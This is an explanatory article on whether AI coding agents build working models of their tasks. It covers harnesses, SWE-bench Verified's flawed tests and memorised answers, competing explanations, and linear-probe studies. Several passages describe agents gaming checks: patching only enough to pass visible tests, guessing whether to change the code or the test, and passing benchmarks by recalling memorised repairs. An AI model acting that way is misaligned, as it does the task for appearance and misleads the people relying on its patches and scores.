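# Do Coding Agents Form a Working Model of Their Task? The Evidence from Agentic Coding and Multi-Step Tool Use

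## What it means for a coding agent to have a model of its task

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and continues until it reports that the task is finished. The language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text and code to predict how a text continues. Programmers give these agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agents complete many of them.

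People disagree about how coding agents carry out their tasks. One view is that an agent works out which parts the program has, how they depend on each other and what the change is for, then uses that understanding to choose its edits. Another is that it relies on more immediate cues, such as a file name that resembles the request, code that looks like code from its training, or a test that goes from failing to passing. Both approaches can produce the same patch, so the difference shows mostly when the cues are misleading.

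### The loop and the software around it

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains the parts of a coding agent by building a small one called Ark. Ark has 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which form its central loop. In each round, the software sends the language model standing instructions, the user's task and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model replies with brief reasoning and a request for one of five tools: list the files in a folder, read a file, search for a string, run the project's tests, or finish and submit a patch (the lines to remove and add). The software runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends everything again. The loop stops when the model asks to finish or the software reaches its limit on rounds. Other agents also let the model edit files and test the result before finishing.

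The harness is everything in this arrangement except the language model: the instructions, the tools, the record and the loop. Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*, a programmer's guide from March 2026, defines a coding agent as software that "acts as a harness for an LLM" (a large language model). The context is the text in front of the model when it produces its next output, and the trajectory is the full record of reasoning, tool requests and tool outputs on one task. Language models are stateless, as Valente points out, so nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the harness sends it again. Any picture an agent has of a project at its fortieth step therefore has to come from the context or from parametric memory, which is what the model knows from training rather than from reading during the task.

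People can easily credit a model with behaviour that comes from its harness. While developing Ark, Valente noticed that the model sometimes wrote patches for files it had never read, so he added an instruction forbidding this. Someone who saw only the later runs could mistake the effect of that instruction for the model's own good judgement. Scores also depend on the harness. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, reports in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in one public benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The choice of model matters too. Two freely available Qwen models did poorly in Ark, and Valente replaced them with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which solved 8 of his 10 trial tasks. A result about "coding agents" is therefore about a particular model in a particular harness.

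### An order-import program

Consider a small program that brings orders into a shop's database. It has six files, and orders enter it by two routes.

| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| `upload.py` | First route: reads spreadsheets that staff upload and passes each order to `runner.py` |
| `feed.py` | Second route: receives orders from partner shops every night and passes each one to `runner.py` |
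| `quantity.py` | Turns the text in a spreadsheet's quantity column into a number; only `upload.py` uses it |
| `runner.py` | Puts every order through the processing stages and saves the ones that survive |
| `stages.json` | Configuration file that lists the stages: `rules.tidy`, then `rules.validate` |
| `rules.py` | Holds both stages; `validate` turns away orders with no customer or an unknown product |

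Suppose someone asks an agent to make a program reject orders with negative quantities. The only test the agent can see uploads a spreadsheet with a quantity of −3 and checks that the program refuses it.

One agent searches for the word "quantity", finds `quantity.py` and adds two lines that raise an error for any number below zero. The test passes and the agent finishes, but partner shops can still send −3 through the nightly feed. Another agent opens `runner.py`, notices that it reads its stages from `stages.json`, follows the names there to `rules.py` and adds the check to `validate`, which both routes share. The test passes again, and the check also covers the nightly feed.

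The better patch is harder to find because no import statement (the line at the top of a file that loads another file) leads to `rules.py`. Instead, `runner.py` loads it by name while the program runs, so an agent that starts at `upload.py` and follows the imports never reaches it. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) includes the same kind of dependency in a benchmark that tests whether agents grasp a program's architecture. In its generated codebases, roughly a third of the dependencies between files don't appear in imports.

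### Model and cue

An internal task model is a representation of the task's parts, relations and purpose that the agent keeps up to date and uses to choose its actions. For the order-import request, the parts are the six files. The important relation is that both routes meet in `runner.py`, where `stages.json` determines what happens. The purpose is to keep impossible orders out of the database.

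A surface cue is a feature, such as a name, a familiar phrase or a nearby pattern, that correlates with the right answer without determining it. The file name `quantity.py` is one. Using cues is often reasonable, since in many projects the file whose name matches the request is the right place to start. A cue can also lead to the good patch. If `rules.py` had been named `validator.py`, an agent that had traced neither route could have edited it because of the name alone. Because a single edit has many possible causes, a correct patch is weak evidence for a task model and a wrong one is weak evidence against it.

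Integration means combining facts from separate places to reach a conclusion that none of them supports alone. For example, `feed.py` shows that partner orders go to `runner.py`, `runner.py` shows that the stages come from a configuration file, and that file, `stages.json`, lists `rules.validate`. An agent needs all three facts to conclude that a check in `validate` will stop a bad partner order.

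A conceptual decision depends on what the system is for or how it is organised, and local code and visible tests do not settle it. Where to put the new check is one such decision. A harder one would arise if the partner shops reported returned goods as negative quantities. The check in `validate` would then discard legitimate records, and possibly nothing in the six files would show that negative quantities can be valid. Lalit Maganti, a developer who spent three months building SQL tools with AI, made a similar distinction in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Maganti wrote that implementation has a right answer, "at least at a local level", because the code compiles and the tests pass, whereas design has no right answer.

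In practice, the difference between having a model of the task and matching patterns is one of degree. A representation can be partial, as when the agent has connected `upload.py` to `runner.py` but overlooked the feed. It can be local, describing `quantity.py` exactly and nothing else. It can also go unused, as when an agent writes in its reasoning that both routes share `validate` but edits `quantity.py` anyway because that is enough for the test. An agent can also combine pattern matching and modelling in a single run, using a name search to find a starting point and tracing carefully from there. The useful questions are how much of the task a representation covers and how much of the agent's behaviour depends on it.

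### What human programmers carry in their heads

Researchers asked the same question about human programmers forty years ago. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) starts by observing that a program's text holds several kinds of information at once. A reader can look for its function (the goals it serves and the smaller goals that serve those), its data flow (what happens to each piece of data on the way to the output), its control flow (the order in which the steps run) or its states (which conditions trigger which actions). Each view highlights some relations and obscures others.

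Pennington studied which of these organises an expert's memory of a program. In her first study, 80 professional programmers read short program texts, answered questions about them and then judged whether particular lines came from the text. Their answers and response times suggested that memory follows control flow, grouping lines into procedural units such as loops. For the second study, she invited back the 40 who had scored in the top and bottom quarters. They spent 45 minutes with a 200-line program that a firm used to track the space for cables in buildings. Afterwards they did best on questions about control flow and made more errors on function and states. In their written summaries, 57% of the statements concerned procedure and 13% concerned function.

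The programmers then had up to half an hour to modify the program, and the pattern reversed. They now made the fewest errors on data flow and function, and more on control flow. To explain the shift, Pennington borrowed from research on reading the idea that a reader forms both a textbase, which represents the text itself, and a situation model, which represents what the text is about, in this case cables and the room they take up. She called this explanation speculative. She was more confident that the functional layer developed neither quickly nor automatically, and that programmers needed long involvement with the program before they could use it.

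These programmers had ten years' experience on average. After 45 minutes, the stronger half still got about 40% of the questions wrong and the weaker half about 60%, once Pennington had corrected for guessing. They answered without the program in view, so the figures probably understate their working knowledge. Still, even professionals had only part of a model, and their understanding of the program's purpose grew while they were changing the code. A test that questions an agent only once, after a first reading, could miss similar growth.

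Naur (1985) went further in *Programming as Theory Building*, arguing that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads and that the program text is secondary. He took "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Naur held that such a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world matters it handles, justify why each part is the way it is, and respond constructively to a demand for change by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

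Naur's main case is a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. B had the full annotated program text, much written design discussion and A's personal advice. Yet in several major cases B proposed additions that made no use of facilities the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Members of A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible but, in Naur's words, "made entirely ineffective by amorphous additions". The edit to `quantity.py` is a small example of what Naur calls "unintegrated patches", changes that ignore the theory of a program.

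Naur concluded that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". An agent that opens an unfamiliar project is in a worse position than group B, because it has the text but no colleagues to ask. Burke (2026) applies Naur's argument to agents in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, reasoning that the human programmer must still build and hold the theory because the model does not learn during a session. Burke also cites the opposing view, from Donald Knuth's "literate programming", that well-written prose beside the code can convey the theory.

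Naur's paper does not settle the matter for agents. His evidence is two cases, from his own experience or from people close to the work, and he reports no experiment. His argument for impossibility rests on the claim that nobody can write down, as rules or criteria, the similarities that a programmer perceives. This is a reason to doubt that documents can convey a programmer's theory, but less clearly a reason to doubt that a trained network can have one, since a network does not store its knowledge as a list of written rules either. Naur also allowed for a weaker outcome, in which reviving a theory takes much effort and produces one different from the original. An observer can check for his three abilities whether or not the impossibility claim is true.

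### Five tests

Evidence that an agent has a task model has to come from signs of the model, because the model itself can't be observed directly. Five such signs follow from the definition.

1. **It can be read out.** One way is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Another is a reported map, the description of a codebase that an agent writes when someone asks what it currently believes. A map of the order-import program should have the feed passing through `rules.validate`. Both instruments can mislead. A probe may find information that the model never uses, and Sapunov warns that a reported map may differ from what the agent internally represents. His scoring also gives no credit for a map that points to the right folder instead of the right file.

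2. **It survives changes of surface.** If someone renames `quantity.py` to `mod_c.py` and leaves the behaviour of the program alone, the check should still land in `validate`.

3. **It combines facts.** The agent should reach the conclusion about partner orders that needs three files at once. A failure here is ambiguous, because an agent that never opened `stages.json` had nothing to combine; the number of facts that an edit requires and that are in neither the context nor parametric memory is the edit's coherence debt.

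4. **It is kept and revised.** What the agent found out at step 5 should still be available at step 40. If a colleague changes `stages.json` in the meantime and gives the feed a validator of its own, the agent's picture should change once it meets the evidence.

5. **It guides action.** An agent that has worked out that both routes share `validate` should put the check there. If its edit would have been the same without that knowledge, the knowledge did no work.

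An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest. The first and fifth are especially informative together because they separate having a model of the task from using it. Sapunov similarly distinguishes between constructing a belief about a codebase, revising it, and exploiting it in an engineering task, but his first experiments cover only construction.

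### What a passed test suite leaves open

The usual benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, does not directly test any of this. It is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the team behind an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Each task comes from a problem report that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the repair. Its patch then has to pass two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the repair, and checks that the patch has not broken other behavior. The score is the share of tasks on which every test passes.

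To choose the 500 tasks, 93 software developers screened 1,699 from the original benchmark. This screening removed 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The annotators estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Repairs of that size probably seldom require understanding the whole project.

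The screening missed some flawed tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole benchmark.

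In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that the description left open. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three. Another 5.1% had assorted defects. These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3, not to all 500 tasks.

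Flaws of this kind make correct patches fail, so an agent may fail the benchmark even if it had a model of the task. The second problem in OpenAI's post is that an agent can also pass without such a model. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem report for some tasks, which means that their training data included this material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem report does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the Django web framework. Because the model relied on parametric memory to pass, the result does not show whether it understood the code it was given.

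OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor with longer tasks, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise shows a good deal about what agents can get done, but it does not distinguish an agent that traces both routes from one that tries edits until the tests it can run pass. Willison (2025) described coding agents as "brute force tools" in this sense, meaning that with a clear goal and tools for checking progress, they can often iterate their way to a solution.

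Better tests would narrow the gap but not close it. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce correct behaviour, but that only some of these fit the theory of the program. Suppose the order-import program gets a second test, for the partner feed. The agent that edited `quantity.py` sees it fail, copies its two lines into `feed.py` and passes every test. The shop now has the same rule in two places, and if someone adds a third route, it will have no check.

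## Three explanations of why coding agents succeed and fail

Programmers and researchers explain the results of coding agents in three main ways. The task-model explanation is that an agent builds a representation of the task and works from it. The pattern-matching explanation is that the agent reproduces familiar code and follows local cues, and succeeds when these are enough. The missing-facts explanation is that the agent reasons adequately about the information it has and fails when it lacks a fact it needs.

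### The older dispute about understanding

The task-model and pattern-matching explanations continue an argument about whether language models understand what they process. AI researchers used to agree that their systems did not, as Mitchell and Krakauer recount in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). These researchers pointed to the systems' brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation. Large language models ended this agreement. A 2022 survey asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

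The doubters had a good example in BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of everyday arguments. For each argument, the model had to pick which of two statements fitted. One research group then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When the group changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing. Researchers call relying on such cues shortcut learning, and Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that many benchmarks contained shortcuts nobody had noticed.

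Doubters also argued that text teaches a model the form of language without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, but has never been tickled. This argument is weaker for code, because the text of `runner.py` and the rules of Python largely determine what the file does, and an agent can run it to find out. The argument remains strong for what the program is about, such as what a partner shop means by a negative quantity.

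Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether understanding is the wrong category for these systems, whether the systems form concepts like ours, and whether correlations on a huge scale could serve the same purpose as concepts. If they could, it might no longer make sense to call them shortcuts. An agent could therefore have a working model of its task that looks nothing like a human programmer's. The paper describes these positions without choosing among them, and it discusses GPT-3 and its contemporaries, so it offers no evidence about coding agents.

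### The task-model explanation

Some researchers whom Mitchell and Krakauer quote held that language models "likely capture important aspects of meaning". They based this on the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. A model could then learn what `validate` means from what calls it, what it receives and when it raises an error. Their claim was about language, but it extends to coding agents as follows:

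1. Training rewards a model for predicting text correctly. In code, the right continuation often depends on what the program does, for example on the value a variable holds at that point. Training on repairs rewards the same knowledge, because a repair has to change what the program does.
2. There are far too many possible programs to memorise. A network that represents a program's behaviour will therefore predict and repair code better than one that only stores examples.
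3. Researchers have found representations of this kind in networks. The best-known case is a network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, and whose activations contained the state of the board. Others have looked for the state of a program in the same way.
4. A long task needs many edits that fit together. An agent that matched only nearby text would sooner or later contradict its own earlier changes.
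5. Agents complete many long tasks, so they probably represent more of the task than the text nearby.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), rejects this conclusion but accepts something close to the second premise. He argues that language models start making illegal moves in chess because memorised games soon stop helping, since there are only 20 possible positions after White's first move but billions by the middle of the game. On the task-model explanation, the same reasoning implies that a system that keeps performing well after its memorised examples run out must be relying on something else.

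Marcus also partly accepts the Othello finding. He calls it the only solid evidence he has seen of a generative system reliably keeping and using a full model of even modest complexity. A result from one board game gives little support to a claim about software, so the third premise needs evidence from networks that process code.

The first two premises show that a representation would be useful, but that doesn't guarantee that training produces one. A model with a large collection of local habits can perform as if it had a map. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that could navigate Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers randomly blocked 1% of the streets. With a consistent street map, it could easily have found detours. A coding agent might similarly have one habit for spreadsheet uploads and another for partner feeds, and go wrong when someone edits `stages.json`.

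Defenders can fairly reply that a coding agent doesn't need to hold a whole model of its task in its weights, because it can reopen `stages.json`, run the tests and correct itself. But this reply weakens the fourth premise. If failing tests expose contradictions, an agent can finish a long task by making one local repair after another. Completing long tasks is then weaker evidence of a working model than it first appears, and the defenders' case relies more on finding the representation and showing that the agent's edits depend on it.

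### The pattern-matching explanation

Conrad Irwin, a developer at Zed, a company that makes a code editor, set out a version of the pattern-matching explanation in August 2025, in an essay called *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*. He describes good engineers as working in a loop. They form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a second mental model of what the code really does, and then change the code or the requirements where the two differ. Together with Marcus's more general argument, the case is this:

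1. Building software requires someone to keep both mental models and compare them. What distinguishes effective engineers, for Irwin, is their "ability to build and maintain clear mental models".
2. Language models don't keep such models. Irwin sees this in their behaviour: they "assume the code they wrote actually works", guess whether to fix the code or the test when a test fails, and sometimes delete everything and start again.
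3. The reason lies in what they learn. Marcus defines a world model as a set of "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of things in some part of the world. Language models, he argues, learn correlations between pieces of language and never build one.
4. Their success therefore follows familiarity. They play standard chess openings decently and get lost in positions that few games have reached.
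5. The code they write fits its immediate surroundings, but nothing ensures that the whole holds together.

Irwin's claims are more limited than his title suggests. He says that models cannot understand what is going on "beyond a certain complexity". He also says that they fail to notice missing context, favour recent text and invent details, but he calls these weaknesses "hopefully not insurmountable". His evidence is his own experience, without trials or counts.

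In Zed's *We're Not Building AI Features for the Money* (May 2026), he wrote that it was still largely true that language models can't build software. His team had relied too much on agents while building DeltaDB, a system that keeps people and agents working on one shared view of a codebase, and the resulting code "smelled correct" but broke down once anyone tried to extend it. But he also wrote that agents now find edge cases about as well as he does, and that he probably writes less than half of his lines by hand.

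Zed's founder, Nathan Sobo, supports the premise about familiarity. Sequoia Capital's *Why IDEs Won't Die in the Age of AI Coding* summarises his view that models do well on code that is "in distribution", meaning close to their training data. Sobo had used them successfully to wrap a well-documented programming interface, but found them little help with the actual coding of DeltaDB, where the difficulty was deciding what to build. Irwin and Sobo work at the same company and draw on the same project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent observers.

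In one of Marcus's chess examples, ChatGPT correctly said that a queen can't jump over a knight and explained the rule, but in an actual game it sometimes made that move. A coding agent might similarly state a fact and then fail to use it, for example by writing that both order routes share `validate` and then editing `quantity.py`. Marcus's examples come from ChatGPT, o3, o4-mini and Grok 3, all released by mid-2025, so they don't establish how current models behave.

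Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and co-founder of AMI Labs, is a well-known critic of language models, but he makes an exception for code. Brown University (2026) reports a lecture in which he dismissed the bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". His reason, given in Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, is that an intelligent system has to predict the consequences of its actions, and language models can't. In the same interview, he says that they work well for coding and mathematics because there "the mere manipulation of symbols" is more or less what reasoning consists of. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying at a conference that language models can write code but are "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as industrial video.

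It isn't clear how far LeCun's exception extends. He also told Gamble that he doesn't understand how people can think of building agents that cannot predict the results of what they do, and a coding agent is such a system, though one that works on symbols. The code is enough to predict that `validate` will reject −3, but predicting that the new rule will throw away a partner shop's returns requires knowledge of the shop. His remarks therefore give the pattern-matching explanation some support on questions of purpose and very little on the code itself. He also has a commercial interest, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop his alternative.

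A weakness of the pattern-matching explanation is that "familiar" can be stretched to fit any result. Language models can combine elements that never appeared together in training. If every such combination counts as familiar, someone can call any success familiar and any failure unfamiliar after the fact. Defenders of the explanation can answer by deciding in advance what is unfamiliar, for instance by inventing a programming library that no model has seen. The explanation then makes a prediction that could prove false: agents will do badly with the library even when the prompt describes it in full.

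Marcus's third premise is also too strict. He objects that nobody can point to where a network stores all its information about a given person. This shows that the network contains no ordinary database. A representation spread across many activations could still be stable enough to guide an edit, and experiments can test whether it is.

### The missing-facts explanation

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, shift attention from the model to the information it has when it writes. Their argument runs:

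1. An edit is correct only if it agrees with facts elsewhere in the project, such as tests, imports, configuration values and written rules.
2. An agent can have such a fact in two ways. The fact can be in its context, because the agent read it or the harness supplied it, or it can be in the model's parametric memory.
3. The two are interchangeable, so what matters is whether the agent has the fact and not where it came from.
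4. When a required fact is in neither place, the agent usually acts anyway, and guesses.
5. When the facts are present, agents mostly use them correctly. Many failures are therefore failures of supply, and better harnesses and documentation can prevent them.

The shortfall is the coherence debt of an edit, which Mohammadi and colleagues define as

D = |C ∖ (R ∪ K)|

Here C is the set of facts the edit requires, R is the context, and K is parametric memory. The formula counts the facts in C that are in neither R nor K.

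For example, an agent needs three facts to know that the check for negative quantities in `validate` will stop a bad partner order, one each from `feed.py`, `runner.py` and `stages.json`. The program is private, so K contains none of them. An agent that has read only `runner.py` has one of the three facts, so its debt is 2. If it opens the other two files, or if the harness puts them in the prompt, the debt falls to 0.

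The result depends on which facts count as required. Mohammadi and colleagues define C relative to the tests that judge the patch and the approach the patch takes. Judged by the single visible test, the edit to `quantity.py` requires no facts from outside that file, so its debt is 0 even though partner shops can still send −3. A debt of 0 means the agent had the facts it needed to pass the tests, though it may have lacked those it needed to choose a good design.

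Mohammadi and colleagues name three findings that would count against their explanation. The first is that agents succeed reliably when the facts are in neither the context nor memory. The second is that reading arbitrary files predicts success as well as reading the relevant ones. The third is that, when a job is divided among several agents, the damage does not depend on whether the division separates facts that belong together. They also report a limit of their explanation. When a written standard and the working code disagreed, agents followed the standard, even if it prescribed worse code. Missing facts cannot explain this choice, because both facts were present.

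A broader difficulty is that finding the facts is part of the job. The agent that edited `quantity.py` could have read `stages.json`, but it stopped looking, and knowing where to look already takes a rough idea of how the program fits together. In such a case, the missing fact only partly explains the failure. Someone who favours the pattern-matching explanation would say that the agent stopped because the name `quantity.py` matched the request.

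Mohammadi and colleagues can answer that if an agent edits correctly once it has the facts, a harness that delivers them removes the failure, whatever caused the agent to stop looking. This is a good answer for people who build harnesses, but it leaves open who or what must know which facts to deliver, which matters for whether agents model their tasks.

### Can the code hold the theory?

The missing-facts explanation assumes that someone can write down what an agent needs. Naur denied that the most important part of a programmer's knowledge, which he called the theory of the program, can be written down. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, quotes Naur's claim that program text and documentation cannot carry the main design ideas, and replies, "We claim the opposite." He argues that coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory of a program has to be kept outside them,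 mainly in the code.

Monperrus defines "knowledge as code" as knowledge in a programming language or a machine-readable data format that a computer can check by executing it. A programmer or agent can encode something already written, such as an equation from a textbook. They can also learn by execution, which means running a small program, which Monperrus calls a probe, to find something out, then reading the output and writing the answer into code that is kept. A test can later repeat the check, which is an advantage over a manual, because nobody can run a manual to see whether it is out of date.

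He used 29,260 trajectories from agents he ran himself between February and October 2026. About a quarter of the lines of code in them belonged to probes that the agents ran once and never saved. He then searched 24,957 edits from sessions with one harness, Claude Code, for distinctive numbers and names that had first appeared in a program's output. He found them in 11.6% of the edits, compared with 0.12% when he paired sessions with unrelated ones. The 11.6% is a minimum, because an agent can learn from an output without copying anything from it. So agents do sometimes discover missing facts for themselves and record them.

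Code can be tested automatically, but the same data show that agents often don't write the tests. Of the 41 projects Monperrus found that agents had written entirely, 33 had no test suite, even though he had instructed his agents to write tests. Running the program is the only automatic check on the knowledge in those 33 projects. These figures come from one researcher's prototypes.

None of this measures whether an agent that reads the code can recover the program's theory. The argument from forgetful agents shows where the theory would have to be, but not whether it fits there. Monperrus and Naur also mean different things by knowledge. Monperrus follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge can exist in books without anyone knowing it, while Naur meant an ability that a person has. Monperrus replies that an algorithm is an ability in written form. But the order-import program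 contains only the ability to import orders. Naur meant the ability to change the program well, and running it doesn't show anyone how to do that.

Monperrus concedes part of this: "Goals, values and the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed." They go into comments and names, which no test checks. In this respect code is like any other document, and Naur's group B had documents and still failed to use the compiler's existing facilities. Monperrus's case is therefore stronger for how a program behaves than for why it is built as it is, where it is weak.

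Comments could still settle many cases. With a one-line comment in `rules.py` that partner shops report returns as negative quantities, an agent would have reason not to add the new check. But somebody has to foresee that a later reader will need the comment. If Naur is right that nobody can list all such needs in advance, supplying facts will help most with behaviour and least with conceptual decisions.

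### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the three explanations to the five tests for a task model. The entries describe each explanation in its pure form, but an agent may fit different explanations on different tasks.

| Test | Task-model explanation | Pattern-matching explanation | Missing-facts explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can be read out | Probes find what the code does; reported maps include unusual links between files | Probes find mostly names and local form; maps show typical structures and miss unusual links | Maps are right about what the agent has read and blank or wrong about the rest |
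| It survives changes of surface | Renaming has little effect | Renaming does lasting harm, even if the prompt explains the new names | Renaming harms agents that relied on memory; supplying the new facts repairs it |
| It combines facts | Agents draw conclusions from unfamiliar combinations | Agents succeed when the combination resembles known code | Agents succeed when all the facts are present |
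| It is kept and revised | Early findings last, and change when the agent meets new evidence | Late edits contradict early findings and follow recent text | Findings last as long as they stay in the context, and change if the new evidence reaches it |
| It guides action | Edits follow from what the agent worked out | Agents state a rule correctly and then break it | Edits follow from the facts present, and errors trace back to absent ones |

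Several common results fit two explanations equally well. For example, an agent's failure after someone renames a library's functions fits both the pattern-matching and the missing-facts explanations, because renaming removes a cue and also makes memorised facts useless. An experimenter can distinguish between them by putting the new names and rules in the prompt. If the agent then succeeds, the result supports the missing-facts explanation, and if it still fails, the result supports pattern matching.

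The task-model and missing-facts explanations both predict that an agent will succeed once it has every fact. They differ little here because an agent already needs at least a local model of the task to turn several supplied facts into a correct edit. They differ more over what an agent can find and keep track of by itself during a long run.

Pattern matching and missing facts can each explain a patch that passes its tests but sits in the wrong place, like the one in `quantity.py`. The trajectory can help to decide between them. If the agent never opened `feed.py` or `stages.json`, both explanations remain possible. If it had read both files and written down that the two routes share `validate`, it had the facts, so missing facts don't easily explain the edit.

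Success on a famous open-source project is the least informative result because all three explanations predict it. The agent may have a working model of the project, the code may resemble code from its training data, or the agent may have memorized the facts it needs.

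## What a model's internal activations reveal about the program it is editing

Researchers use linear probes to look for a task model inside the network. Each probe reads a hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes for a token (a word or piece of a word) and updates at every layer.

### Training and scoring a probe

To build a linear probe, researchers collect hidden states from many runs and label each one by whether some property held at that moment, for example whether the program passed its tests. They then fit one weight for each number in the hidden state, usually by logistic regression:

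p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w the classifier's weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the property holds. The language model itself is unchanged. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a linear classifier captures only linearly accessible information (*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, 2026).

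The usual score for a probe is the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen moment when the property held than to one when it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An AUC of 0.83 means that the probe ranks about five in six of these pairs correctly, which is different from being right about 83% of moments.

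A probe can also learn a task with little help from the representation. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) adds a control task. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control gives each word a random label. The probe has to learn these labels itself, so a better guide to what the representation contributes is selectivity, the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control.

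A simpler control shuffles the labels across all the examples. This removes any link between the hidden states and the labels, so the probe's score on new examples should drop to 0.5. If the score stays higher, the experiment has a fault, such as test examples leaking into the training data. If it drops, the original probe had found a real association, but the control can't show which one. Suppose programs pass their tests more often late in a run. A probe that detects only how far the run has progressed will score above 0.5 with the real labels and 0.5 with shuffled ones, just as a probe that detects correctness would.

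### From board games to small programs

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the Othello network, which even the sceptic Gary Marcus accepts as evidence. The small network learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes recovered the position of the discs from its hidden states. When the researchers altered the hidden states so that the probes showed a different position, the network's predictions fitted the altered board.

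Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later showed, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that a linear probe could recover the board too. The probe's scores depended on whether they labelled each disc as black or white, or by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. A probe can therefore do badly on a fact that the network does represent if researchers describe that fact in the wrong terms.

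Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied code rather than games. They trained a network on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with five commands, such as "move" and "turn left". Each program was preceded by a specification, which consisted of five examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The training data never showed the grid partway through a program. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications.

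As the network wrote each command, Jin and Rinard used probes to predict the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's hidden states. The linear probe scored 63.2 out of 100 on the three combined, and the most flexible probe scored 82.3. Jin and Rinard then asked whether the hidden states held only a list of the commands so far, which the probe had learned to interpret. They kept the commands and changed their meanings. If the network stored only the list, new probes should have learned the new meanings equally well. With left and right exchanged, the new linear probe scored 57.3 and the new flexible probe 80.6. With a more thorough scrambling, the scores were 53.1 and 76.1.

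These drops are evidence that the network represented what the commands do. The drops are small for the flexible probe, so much of its score may come from the probe's own computation. The setting also differs greatly from a coding agent's, since the programs have no loops, conditions or separate files.

### Probing coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (July 2026), Silva, Tu and Monperrus applied the method to agents working on real codebases. They ran two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in the mini-swe-agent harness. The agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro up to ten times each, producing 22,714 trajectories and 79,480 edits.

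Silva and colleagues checked the program for four properties after every edit and used each result as the label until the next edit. They recorded a hidden state every five tokens, 22.4 million in all, at five of the network's layers. They kept all runs of the same task together in either the training data or the test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising how a task usually turns out. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

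| Property | Holds when | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | the program parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | it passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | a test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

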